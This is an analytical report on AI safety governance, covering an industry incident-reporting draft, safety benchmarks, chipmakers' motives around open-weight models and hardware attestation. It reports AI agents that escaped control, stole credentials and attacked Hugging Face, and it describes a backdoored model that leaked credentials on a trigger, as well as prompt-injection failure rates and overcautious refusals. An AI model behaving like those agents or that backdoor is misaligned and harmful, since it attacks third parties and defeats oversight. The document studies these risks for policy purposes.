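SAFE did not exist in July, and OpenAI has not joined the alliance, so OpenAI broke no SAFE rule. The incident is a useful test of the draft because its main dates are public. Axios and Cybersecurity Dive give the length of each deadline but not the event that starts it. The deadlines could plausibly run from the end of the attack on Monday 13 July or from OpenAI's discovery of its agents' role on Monday 20 July.

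| Step | Due, counting from 13 July | Due, counting from 20 July | Nearest actual disclosure by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the affected organisation | At once, 13 July | At once, 20 July | Public disclosure, 21 July |
| Confidential report, four business days | 17 July | 24 July | Public disclosure, 21 July |
| Preliminary public report, 30 days | 12 August | 19 August | Public disclosure, 21 July; technical report, 26 August |

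The starting point decides whether OpenAI would have met the four-day deadline. Counting from the end of the attack, its disclosure on 21 July was two business days late. Counting from the discovery, it was three business days early. (A public announcement is not a confidential report to SAFE, which would presumably need more detail, but it shows when OpenAI was able to say something.)

The technical report of 26 August missed the 30-day deadline by 14 days or by seven, depending on which start date is used. But the draft requires only a preliminary report by that deadline, and OpenAI could argue that its first announcement, which named the escape, the stolen credentials and the exploits, met this requirement. To settle the matter, the drafters would need to specify what a preliminary report must contain.

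Counting the deadline from discovery is fairer, since a company can't report what it doesn't know. American securities rules similarly give a listed company four business days to disclose a cyber incident after it decides the incident is material. But a company with poor monitoring gets more time. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own agents, and that delay is one of the most important facts about the incident. A rule could count from discovery but require the company to report the dates of both the incident and its discovery, so that slow detection would at least be on record.

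### The comparison with aviation

The Linux Foundation and Boitano both cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others use it to report mistakes and close calls in confidence, and NASA removes names before a report enters the database. NASA can't punish pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration can, but it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly.

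SAFE has no equivalent protection. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* cites a line in the draft saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". A company that preserved its agent's logs for SAFE might later have to hand them to the lawyers of the firm its agent attacked. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Security teams have long exchanged information about attackers, but they usually describe attacks on their own companies, whereas SAFE reports would cover what their own systems did to others.

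The flight-recorder comparison also treats two separate parts of aviation safety as one. Recorders mainly serve crash investigators, who have legal powers to demand evidence. NASA's scheme handles lesser events and relies on pilots' trust. SAFE would do both jobs without the legal powers or the immunity. Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, argues that SAFE can work only as a way of learning. He says disclosure rules with short deadlines encourage companies to share the minimum.

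*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists seven design choices for such a system, including which events to cover, whether to accept near misses, how to enforce reporting and whether reporters stay anonymous. The SAFE draft is fairly specific about the first two but weak on enforcement and anonymity. This could hurt near-miss reporting most, because a company can usually keep a near miss to itself. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable reports (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). He notes that an agent that tests a boundary and fails makes no headlines, yet other companies running similar agents need to know about it.

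### Model Risk Bench and the Safety Index

Companies can already use Model Risk Bench, which Nvidia released on 1 December with Microsoft and other alliance members. It consists of a taxonomy of risks, tests for them, and methods of post-training (training a finished model further to change its behaviour).

Nvidia and Microsoft wrote the taxonomy. In October they had published a joint paper that divided the benchmark's five categories, which run from cybersecurity to bias, into 30 narrower types of risk. They put the list on GitHub for others to revise. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super*, the tests cover problems such as insecure code and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. If a bank found that its customer-service model gave out account details to callers who claimed to be relatives, it could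 train the model on conversations in which the right answer is to decline, then test it again. The second test would need new questions, because the model could have memorised the answers to the first.

Such training can easily make a model overcautious, which Hugging Face's staff found can hinder defenders. A model that refuses everything will pass any test made up only of harmful requests. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has built the taxonomy into its Safety Index, a ranking of open-weight and closed models. The index tests models on both harmful and legitimate requests, so developers can see whether stronger safeguards have made a model less useful.

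No test of behaviour can establish that a model is free of tampering. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an open-weight model from Alibaba. The model revealed a project's credentials when a particular trigger appeared in its input. A tester who didn't include the trigger would probably have noticed nothing. In their October paper, Microsoft and Nvidia therefore advise companies to check a model's cryptographic signature before testing its behaviour. A valid signature rules out later tampering, but not a backdoor the publisher put there.

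The Safety Index also raises a question of independence. Nvidia and Microsoft both train their own models, though they do not set the scores in the ranking, which Artificial Analysis runs. But the choice of taxonomy affects the ranking, because a harm missing from the list may go untested and so not lower any model's score. None of the five categories is named for loss of control, the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, although some of the 30 narrower types may cover parts of it.

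The index can still be legitimate, since the people who know a field well enough to classify its risks often work for companies with something to sell, and a public list is open to correction. A second ranking with different tests is a useful check. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, runs one called the Frontier Hazard Tracker, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports its first results. One test was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, with a failure rate of 94.3%, against 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Gray Swan is also developing 12 safety benchmarks with Nvidia, so testers evidently can publish results that embarrass a vendor they work with. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

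### Whether the alliance is more than a symbol

At a conference in Prague, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, was asked whether the alliance was merely a symbolic gesture by companies that would never share information with rivals. Tech.eu reports that he said its success would depend on the participants, and pointed to how many there were. He conceded that some would always ask whether sharing was good for their own business. Asked why OpenAI was missing, he said that several big companies had not signed and that the Linux Foundation had hundreds of applicants still to vet, which leaves it unclear whether OpenAI had applied.

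Futurum Group warned buyers that a long member list shows coordination but proves very little about whether open models are the safer choice for defenders. Joining appears to commit a company to little, since the alliance's most demanding proposal is a set of draft rules without penalties.

The software is better evidence of real work. Okta has contributed code for giving agents verifiable identities, and Amazon has contributed Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what. Microsoft has added PyRIT, a toolkit for finding risks in AI systems. Nvidia released NOOA, a research framework meant to make agents easier to test and audit. Anyone can inspect and use these tools. But PyRIT and Cedar existed well before July 2026, so the alliance can claim credit only for bringing them together.

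The charge of lobbying is harder to dismiss, partly because Weatherford came close to accepting it. He explained the alliance by pointing to discussions in the White House and the legislature about new laws on open and closed models, and said Nvidia was "trying to get in front of this conversation". Futurum Group called the timing convenient, given the dispute over Kimi K3. On open versus closed models, Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* argues that safety depends on permissions, logs and other controls around an agent, not only on whether a model's weights are open. SAFE would apply to both kinds of model.

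That answer is sound but limited, and it also suits a company that wants open models to stay legal. The October paper is some evidence that the safety work is more than lobbying. In it, Nvidia and Microsoft acknowledge that anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safety behaviour, and that safeguards run by the original provider "are no longer universally enforceable". Opponents of open-weight models make the same point, and a paper written only to lobby would probably have left it out.

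## Why chipmakers take part

When Mark Weatherford defended the alliance in Prague, he said that Nvidia wanted to get ahead of the debate about new AI laws and "to bring reality to the conversation", according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). This goal doesn't explain why Qualcomm built support for signed photographs into a phone processor, or why Nvidia has promised computing time to British universities. At least six motives are plausible. Any of them could lead a company to say that it takes safety seriously, so the best way to tell them apart is to look at which rules the company supports or resists.

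A company that wants to head off laws will make promises when legislation looks close, and will prefer rules it can help write to duties that a regulator can enforce. A company that wants broad demand for its chips will defend open-weight models, because thousands of firms can run them on their own machines. A company that sells safety hardware should want binding rules that require such hardware, because they would increase its sales. A company can't easily want those rules and also want to avoid regulation, so its attitude to binding rules is a useful test of which motive is stronger.

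The other three motives have less to do with politics. Banks and hospitals demand secure machines, so chipmakers would do some security work even if governments had no interest in AI. A chipmaker that also trains models has its weights and reputation to protect, and it will probably concentrate on its own models and on problems that have recently embarrassed it. Finally, executives may worry that AI will hurt people, and the clearest evidence of that would be their support for a measure that reduced their sales.

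### The economics of models and chips

Two products are complements if a lower price for one raises demand for the other. Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed the case in 1838 with copper and zinc, which manufacturers combine to make brass. AI models and computing are also complements. Suppose three firms each have a job for an AI system, worth $100, $60 and $30 respectively, and the computing for each job costs $20. If the only suitable model is a closed one whose developer charges $50 per job, the total is $70 and only the first firm goes ahead. With a free open-weight model, the total falls to $20 and all three firms buy computing, which triples the chip supplier's sales without any cut in its prices.

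Bluewin, a Swiss news site, says Nvidia has an interest in the alliance because it earns money from the hardware on which all models run, so a more open and varied market means more potential demand. Nvidia's accounts fit this explanation only loosely. Tom's Hardware reports that sales to hyperscale customers rose 71% in the year to October 2026, while sales to smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises rose 195%, which increased the second group's share of data-centre revenue from about 31% to 44%. But some of those smaller clouds rent their machines to closed-model developers, as CoreWeave does to OpenAI, so the figures don't show how much of the growth came from open models.

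Nvidia also has a large stake in the success of closed models. According to Reuters reporting carried by Interaksyon, it has invested in OpenAI and planned to support an OpenAI data-centre project in Ohio with $250 billion, later reduced to $120 billion. Nvidia benefits from more AI of every kind, and open models help protect it from depending on a few big buyers.

The same reasoning applies to safety rules. A rule that makes developers test every model in thousands of simulated situations increases demand for computing, and a rule that delays the training of new models reduces it. These effects may differ greatly in size. If a rule made customers spend an extra $2 on Nvidia's security hardware for every $100 they now spend on its data-centre products, Nvidia would gain about $2.2 billion a quarter at its latest sales. If a slowdown cut those sales by a tenth, it would lose $10.8 billion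 a quarter. Both percentages are invented, but safety rules would have to bring a company in this position a lot of new revenue to make up for even a mild slowdown.

Chipmakers can also gain from a standard that costs them money. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a firm may profit from a cost imposed on its whole industry if its competitors' costs rise more. Nvidia, for example, could gain from a standard requiring a security feature that its chips already had but a smaller designer would have to develop from scratch. Standards based on open-source tools offer less of an advantage because competitors can adopt the tools too.

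Companies may do voluntary safety work to head off a law. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled firms that restrain themselves just enough to make campaigners give up on legislation in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). They found that American companies cut their toxic emissions more where conservation groups were stronger. On this theory, voluntary safety work can be real, but companies will do less of it once the threat of a law fades.

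### The letter for open weights

On 24 July 2026, Jensen Huang published a letter, signed by Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and others, that asked lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", as AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reports. OpenAI had just admitted that its agents attacked Hugging Face, and American lawmakers had responded with a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI models. A kill switch is a particular problem for open-weight models, because a developer can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. The Trump administration was also considering sanctions on Chinese developers of open models.

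The letter's signers admitted that open weights carry distinct risks, but argued that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that outsiders may not notice. They said open weights let many researchers look for flaws and develop safeguards. According to *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models* (Ergocun, 2026), the signers also defended distillation as a legitimate technique and asked policymakers to expand access to computing and invest in shared datasets and evaluation frameworks. A chip supplier such as Nvidia would be expected to ask for wider access to computing, though universities with no stake in the company often ask for it too.

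Anthropic declined to sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that sufficiently capable open-weight models could help people develop biological weapons from publicly available information, according to Business Standard's *Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront in US*. The signers' argument that many researchers can find flaws doesn't fully answer him. It works well for accidental faults, which users want to repair, but someone who wants help with a pathogen will keep the unrepaired copy. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells access to closed models. But OpenAI's business depends on closed models too, and it later signed the letter, as TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'* notes, so a company's main source of income doesn't always predict its position.

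Over the summer the administration told leading developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests. Business Standard describes this as a win for Nvidia and others who oppose extra regulatory hurdles, though it is unclear whether the letter influenced the decision. When Nvidia launched the alliance three days after the letter, it had asked for something slightly different. In a post quoted in Semafor's *Nvidia launches new security initiative for open-source AI*, it wanted governments to keep capable open models available to defenders, but to combine them with safeguards, a ban on malicious use, rigorous evaluation and quick repairs. Government tests would be one way to provide that evaluation.

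### The purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia made a much larger bet on open models on 3 September, when it confirmed its agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The site hosts over three million models, and more than 200,000 companies use it, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Nvidia expects the sale to close in the first half of 2027. However, NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the Justice Department is looking into the effect on competition, including whether Nvidia would control one of the main channels developers use to share AI models. The inquiries are not evidence of wrongdoing and may lead to nothing.

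A chipmaker gains from a large library of free models, and gains more if they run best on its own chips. Huang has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting other companies' accelerators and that "Nvidia compute will not be required". Critics point out that Nvidia could keep this promise and still make the site's models run fastest on its hardware. Chip designers that now use Hugging Face to test and optimise their products may hesitate to rely on a site that a competitor owns.

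Intel faced a similar difficulty when it made products that complemented its processors. In *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets* (2007), Annabelle Gawer and Rebecca Henderson found that Intel needed other firms to enter these markets, but those firms had good reason to fear that Intel would squeeze them later. Intel used its organisational structure and internal processes to reassure them. Huang's promise has the same purpose, but a promise in a blog post is easier to abandon than an organisational structure.

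The purchase could also give Nvidia a kind of control over safety that it lacks as a chip seller, because the owner of Hugging Face could refuse to host a model or ask for test results first. But a developer whose model was refused could still publish it elsewhere, and Huang has promised to support open models "from every model builder", which suggests that he doesn't plan to set strict admission rules.

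### Huang on catastrophe and slowing down

On 12 September Amodei called for AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably. Huang disagreed and called it irresponsible to scare people. He told CBS News that "2030 is not going to be the end of the world" and put the chance at 0%, according to Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*.

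Huang gave a fuller argument on 14 September at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. Soha's *Jensen Huang bác bỏ thuyết tận thế* reports that he distinguished between technical faults that have already happened and scenarios in which AI destroys civilisation. He said engineers can trace and fix the faults, and prevent more of them with sandboxes and independent testing similar to a financial audit. He thought the probabilities people attach to such scenarios had no scientific basis, and recalled earlier warnings that AI would soon replace radiologists.

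This position is coherent, and many people who worry about catastrophe would welcome the testing. Its weak point is that Huang puts the probability of catastrophe at zero. If nobody has a scientific basis for estimating that probability, neither does he. His CBS remark was also about 2030, so it doesn't address the concerns of people who expect the danger later.

Huang does accept some pauses. Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi* reports that he told the conference that laboratories could slow or stop their own work, without waiting for the government, if they felt they were losing control of it. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) contrasts a similar remark from August with the CBS interview. The two views are compatible, since a laboratory can lose control of an experiment without the world ending. Huang and Amodei disagree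 mainly about who should decide on a pause. Huang would leave it to each laboratory, whereas Amodei wants companies to coordinate because he thinks competition makes it hard for any of them to slow down alone. President Trump telephoned during the conference to argue against a slowdown, and Huang told him that he was right and that they wouldn't let it happen.

Huang also questions the motives of those who want to slow down. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports the accusation in its headline, and on CBS Huang suggested that some companies want relief from existing laws. He may have a point, since competitors who agree to limit output could need protection from competition law. But Amodei also proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, which would be an odd request from someone trying to avoid liability. Huang's own motives can be questioned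 too, because a slowdown would reduce the need for the chips Nvidia sells.

### China and the change of leadership

Huang's tone on exports has changed more than his views on AI risk. In December 2025 he said he supported export control, but that Nvidia should offer "the most competitive chips we can to the Chinese market" (Los Angeles Times, *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, 2025). He was in Washington to press senators to drop a provision that would have made sales to China harder (Combs, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang courts Washington amid China chip export debate*, 2025). A year later, Senator Elizabeth Warren said he had succeeded and that Nvidia had gained another year without new restrictions (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

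Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 (Scribner (2026), in *What we know about Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim CEO*). While Colette Kress was interim chief executive, Nvidia's board set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee of three directors. Nvidia says the committee will meet at least quarterly, retain outside experts and oversee the staff responsible for national security and trade compliance. The committee's stated duties don't include the behaviour of Nvidia's models, so Nvidia will have to extend them or form another committee to meet the White House accord.

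Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November after President Trump intervened, according to Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. The Standard's *Trump intervened in Nvidia reinstatement* cites people familiar with the matter who said Trump and Vice President JD Vance thought only Huang could protect American open-weight models. If these sources are right, Huang's campaign for open models has brought him political support as well as potential customers for Nvidia.

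At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics" (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)). He told senators that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to "comply fully", and described a new chief compliance officer and software to help detect smuggling (Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026)). These changes look like an effort to repair Nvidia's reputation, since many came after the scandal. They also leave Nvidia free to lobby over the policy itself, though that may now be harder. Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Saga Has Reinvigorated Washington’s China Hawks* reports that the affair has strengthened officials and lawmakers who want to regulate AI and restrict chip exports.

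### Which rules Nvidia supports

The table compares Nvidia's public positions with their probable effect on its sales. The estimates in the third column are rough judgements.

| Measure | Position of Nvidia or Huang | Probable effect on chip sales | Motive that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider access to computing and public investment in shared training assets | Asked for both, July 2026 | Increase | Broad demand for chips |
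| Sandboxes and independent testing | Supports them | Small increase | Safety products, or concern about harm |
| White House accord: internal controls, an auditor and a board committee | Signed, September 2026 | Very little | Heading off laws, or reputation |
| A laboratory pausing its own work when it loses control | Supports it | Small, temporary decrease | Concern about harm |
| A coordinated slowdown | Opposes it | Decrease | Broad demand for chips |
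| Early restrictions on open-weight models | Opposes them | Decrease | Broad demand for chips |
| Tighter limits on sales to China | Lobbied against them in 2025; now promises to comply with policy | Decrease | Broad demand for chips |
| A joint public and private regulator for AI | Opposed it, 2026 | Unclear | Heading off laws |

Nvidia's interest in sales explains most of these positions. Huang's acceptance of pauses is a partial exception, though pauses would cost Nvidia little unless many laboratories stopped at once. His opposition to a joint regulator is harder to explain by sales alone, because a regulator might have required more testing and security hardware. A company mainly interested in selling safety products would probably have welcomed one. So far, Nvidia therefore seems to care more about avoiding outside control than about creating a captive market for those products.

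The positions in the table could be sincere. Someone with no Nvidia shares could hold all of them if they thought that catastrophe was very unlikely and that China would benefit from American restraint. Huang's interests and his stated beliefs support the same position on nearly every question, so his public positions reveal little about which matters more.

### What $250 million buys

A donation isn't better evidence of concern than a speech merely because it costs money. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed that an expensive act can reveal a hidden quality only if people who have the quality find the act cheaper or easier than people who lack it. A gift that an indifferent company could make as easily as a worried one therefore doesn't show concern.

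Nvidia has promised computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Most of it will go to the wider research community, with a share for Imperial College London and two new laboratories, BOLD (led by Oxford) and SOFAIR (led by University College London). Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026 and $115.8 billion in the next one, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). The promise comes to $50 million a year, which Nvidia took in about every 68 minutes in the July quarter and every 57 minutes in the October quarter.

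The true cost may be even lower, because Nvidia will pay British cloud companies that use its chips to provide the computing, and they may spend some of the money on more Nvidia hardware. The research will also involve OpenShell and Sentry, Nvidia's own products for controlling AI agents, so it may improve what Nvidia sells. These benefits don't make the gift insincere, but a company unconcerned about harm could also have found it worthwhile.

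The sum looks very different to the people who will use it. Nvidia gave no hourly price, but if renting one accelerator costs $2.50 an hour, running it continuously for a year would cost $21,900, and $50 million would pay for about 2,280 of them. At $5 an hour, it would pay for about 1,140. For comparison, the University of Bristol's Isambard-AI, one of Britain's main public supercomputers for AI, has 5,448 Nvidia superchips of an older generation. If 40 research groups shared the donation equally, each could use 57 accelerators all year at the lower price.

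Such a group could study what happens when hundreds of agents share a sandbox, an experiment that most universities would struggle to afford. The gift's value to research therefore depends more on how easily researchers can get the computing and whether they can publish results that embarrass Nvidia than on its share of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia and its partners still have to agree on the providers, technical design and commercial terms.

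### The other chipmakers

AMD, Intel, Qualcomm and Arm have mostly joined technical groups, which suggests that customers and products matter more to them than preventing new laws. Qualcomm, for example, can sell phone makers a processor that signs photographs securely, and Arm earns more in royalties if a security feature makes its designs more attractive. This is an inference from the companies' businesses and memberships, and their executives may have other reasons.

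AMD shares some of Nvidia's interests. Both companies gained from an August 2025 deal that allowed them to sell certain chips in China in return for 15% of the revenue, as the Los Angeles Times reported. AMD should also benefit from open models, because customers who run a model on their own machines can choose whose chips to buy. But AMD has an obvious reason to dislike Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, so their shared interest in open models doesn't mean the two companies agree on who should control how those models are distributed.

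Google and Amazon both sell computing on chips they design, and both would probably sell less of it in a slowdown. Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said that Amodei's essay "points towards the right path forward", while Amazon did not endorse an industry-wide slowdown and said it saw no choice "between progress and safety", according to Financial Express. Selling chips evidently doesn't determine a company's position on a slowdown. Google also competes to build the most capable models, and an agreed slowdown would let it spend more time on safety without falling behind the other companies that took part.

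## Proving what hardware and software a model runs on

A chipmaker's motives matter less where customers can check its work. A company that rents a server normally has to trust the cloud company about what the machine is and what software it runs. Attestation replaces part of that trust with a calculation the customer can do. A model developer can't provide attestation alone, because the proof depends on a secret placed in the chip at the factory.

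### From the factory to a signed report

The secret is a private key, a number that a chip uses to produce digital signatures. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't forge one. Every Nvidia H100 accelerator has its own private key, "burned into the fuses" during production, according to *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a guide by the security vendor Edgeless Systems. Nvidia then issues a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to a genuine H100. Nvidia's root certificate authenticates an intermediate certificate, which authenticates the chip's, so a verifier that trusts the root can check the rest of the chain.

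The chip also has to record what software it loads. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) describes a common arrangement in which code fixed permanently in the hardware starts first. This code measures the next piece of start-up code by computing its hash, the same kind of short number that C2PA uses for pictures, and then runs it. That piece does the same for the next, and so on up to the operating system. Because each piece is measured before it runs, a tampered file can't stop its own hash from being recorded.

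Many devices combine the measurements in a register that software can add to but not overwrite. In a toy version, the register starts at zero, and for each new measurement the device multiplies the register's old value by 31, adds the measurement and keeps the last four digits. If somebody alters the firmware, its measurement could change from 4127 to 0962.

| File | Measurement | Register with genuine firmware | Register with altered firmware |
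|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 4127, or 0962 if altered | 4127 | 0962 |
| Bootloader | 8850 | 6787 | 8672 |
| Operating-system kernel | 3306 | 3703 | 2138 |

The bootloader and the kernel are the same in both cases, but the final values differ. In the toy version, the altered firmware could falsely report the bootloader's measurement as 6965, which would bring the register back to 6787. Real devices use hash functions for which nobody knows a practical way to find such a number. For example, Nvidia (2025) says its network devices use one called SHA-384.

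### One exchange, with and without altered firmware

Suppose a model developer rents this server and stores an encrypted copy of its model's weights there. The developer keeps the decryption key on its own computer, which acts as the verifier.

1. The rented server asks for the key. The verifier sends back a fresh random number, called a nonce, such as 58204.
2. The chip signs a report containing 58204 and the register value, 3703. It returns the report with its certificates.
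3. The verifier follows the certificates up to the vendor's root and asks whether the vendor has revoked any of them. It checks the signature and the nonce, then compares 3703 with the value the vendor has published for approved software.
4. If everything matches, the verifier sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the attested machine.

If an administrator at the cloud company has installed the altered firmware, the report contains 2138 and the verifier withholds the key. Changing 2138 to 3703 would invalidate the signature. If she reused yesterday's genuine report, it would contain yesterday's nonce. She could also sign a false report with her own key, but she would have no certificate from the vendor for that key.

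Modern accelerators normally refuse unsigned firmware, so comparing measurements with approved values is most useful against old firmware that has a valid signature and a known flaw. As a further safeguard, some devices derive their signing key from the firmware's measurement, so different firmware produces a different key. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) allows this in one of its certificate schemes.

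Customers can have a service act as the verifier. Nvidia's service fetches the expected values, checks signatures and revocations, compares the measurements and returns a signed result, according to Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, who work at Intel and Nvidia. For a server with an Intel processor and an Nvidia accelerator, Intel offers a joint check in which it verifies its own processor and forwards the accelerator's report to Nvidia.

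### Confidential computing with an accelerator

Once the server has the key, it decrypts the weights, which confidential computing must then protect. Intel's version for server processors is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both protect a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares physical hardware with others. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the cloud company's software never has. An accelerator is a separate device, so it needs its own protection and a secure connection to the processor. According to Edgeless Systems, Nvidia's H100 was the first accelerator with a full set of these features. Nvidia added the software support in July 2023.

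The processor and the accelerator encrypt the data they exchange, including the commands that tell the accelerator what to calculate. Nvidia's newer Blackwell accelerators also encrypt the data they send to each other. But the H100 does not encrypt its main memory. It relies on hardware barriers that stop the processor and other devices from reading the protected part, and on the difficulty of tapping memory that sits in the same package as the accelerator chip.

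The cloud company can still see how much data moves and when, measure how much power the machine draws, and switch the machine off. Whoever controls the software inside the virtual machine can read everything there, including users' prompts, unless that software is written to prevent it. Confidential mode therefore protects a model developer from its cloud company more readily than it protects the public from the developer.

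It also turns off some of the accelerator's performance measurements, because they could leak information about the data. Without those measurements, it is harder for an outsider to work out what kind of calculation a customer is running, as some proposals for monitoring AI development require.

### What the protection costs

Customers might leave the protection off if it slowed their models a lot. Asad and Grunseid ran the same jobs with and without it on one server with Intel TDX and eight Nvidia B200 accelerators (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). Wang, Waqas and Smith tested a single H100, an older accelerator, on Google's cloud (*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, 2026).

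| Test | Accelerators | Model and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), 32 requests at a time, long answers | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | The same | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters), 16 to 64 requests at a time, unmodified serving software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Training in-house models of about 41 and 43 billion parameters | 10–13% |
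| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B (7 billion parameters), 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B (30 billion parameters), 5 requests a second | 17.5% |

The last two figures are calculated from the measured speeds. Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower speed, which gives the extra capacity an operator would need to buy. A service that needed 1,000 H100s for the Qwen model would need about 210 more in confidential mode, or about 30 more if the loss were 3%.

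Much of the variation comes from software. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one command to the accelerator took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. Common serving software sends about 185 commands in each step, which generates the next token for a batch of requests, so the extra 12.25 microseconds per command should add about 2.27 milliseconds per step. In a test with Qwen3.5-9B, the time per step rose by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79.

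Programmers can avoid most of this delay by bundling commands. They can also let the accelerator keep calculating while it sends earlier results back. With such changes, another model on a single B200 ran at practically full speed in most tests. The slowdown from encrypting traffic between accelerators is harder to avoid, and encryption slowed those links by 10 to 18%. Training needs a lot of this traffic, and so does reading a long prompt when several accelerators share the work. On eight B200s, the slowdown for MiniMax-M2.7 rose to about 14% when answers were only 256 tokens long.

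Neither test measured whether the protection works. Wang and colleagues ran theirs without Secure Boot, which checks start-up software, so their set-up was not a complete secure system. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which probably has an interest in low figures, though their method is detailed enough for others to repeat. Both tests used Intel processors, so they provide little evidence about AMD's SEV-SNP.

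### Who wrote the specifications

A server may contain an Intel processor, Nvidia accelerators, and a network card and drives from two other companies. A verifier can check them together only if they report in compatible ways. Four specifications provide much of this compatibility.

Caliptra is a free design for a root of trust that companies can build into their own chips. According to Microsoft's announcement of the project, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed it. Version 2.0, published by the open-hardware group CHIPS Alliance (2025), measures the code a chip loads and signs the measurements with keys derived from a secret unique to that chip. It takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre and creates its chain of keys in under 200 milliseconds. Outsiders can inspect the circuit design and the firmware, which they usually can't do with a company's private root of trust.

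The specification lists commitments to use Caliptra in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and in AMD's server chips. Nvidia helped write the specification, but its accelerators are not on the list. In October 2025, CHIPS Alliance (2025) released version 2.1 of the circuit design, with cryptography intended to withstand quantum computers. This matters because a chip may have to prove its identity for many years.

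SPDM sets out the messages a device uses to prove its identity and report its measurements. DMTF, an industry association for managing computer equipment, publishes it. The May 2025 version credits 41 people, including eight from Intel, three from Nvidia, two from Qualcomm and one each from AMD and Arm. It also credits people from Google and Alibaba, which train models, but none from OpenAI or Anthropic. In February 2026 the SPDM specifications became an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

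Products can take years to adopt new versions of SPDM. Nvidia's network cards, data processing units and newest NVLink switch still use version 1.1, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. DMTF published that version in 2020.

TDISP lets an attested device read and write a confidential virtual machine's private memory directly. Without it, the processor has to copy encrypted data through a shared area. TDISP comes from PCI-SIG, the industry group behind PCI Express, which is the standard connection between a processor and its add-on devices. PCI-SIG introduced it as an optional extension after almost two years of work, according to *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* (Solomon, 2023). *[PATCH v3 03/13] PCI/TSM*, a proposed change to the Linux operating system, lists Intel's, AMD's and Arm's protected areas among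 those TDISP supports. Intel also publishes the *TEE-IO Device Validation Utility* for checking that other companies' devices work with its processors.

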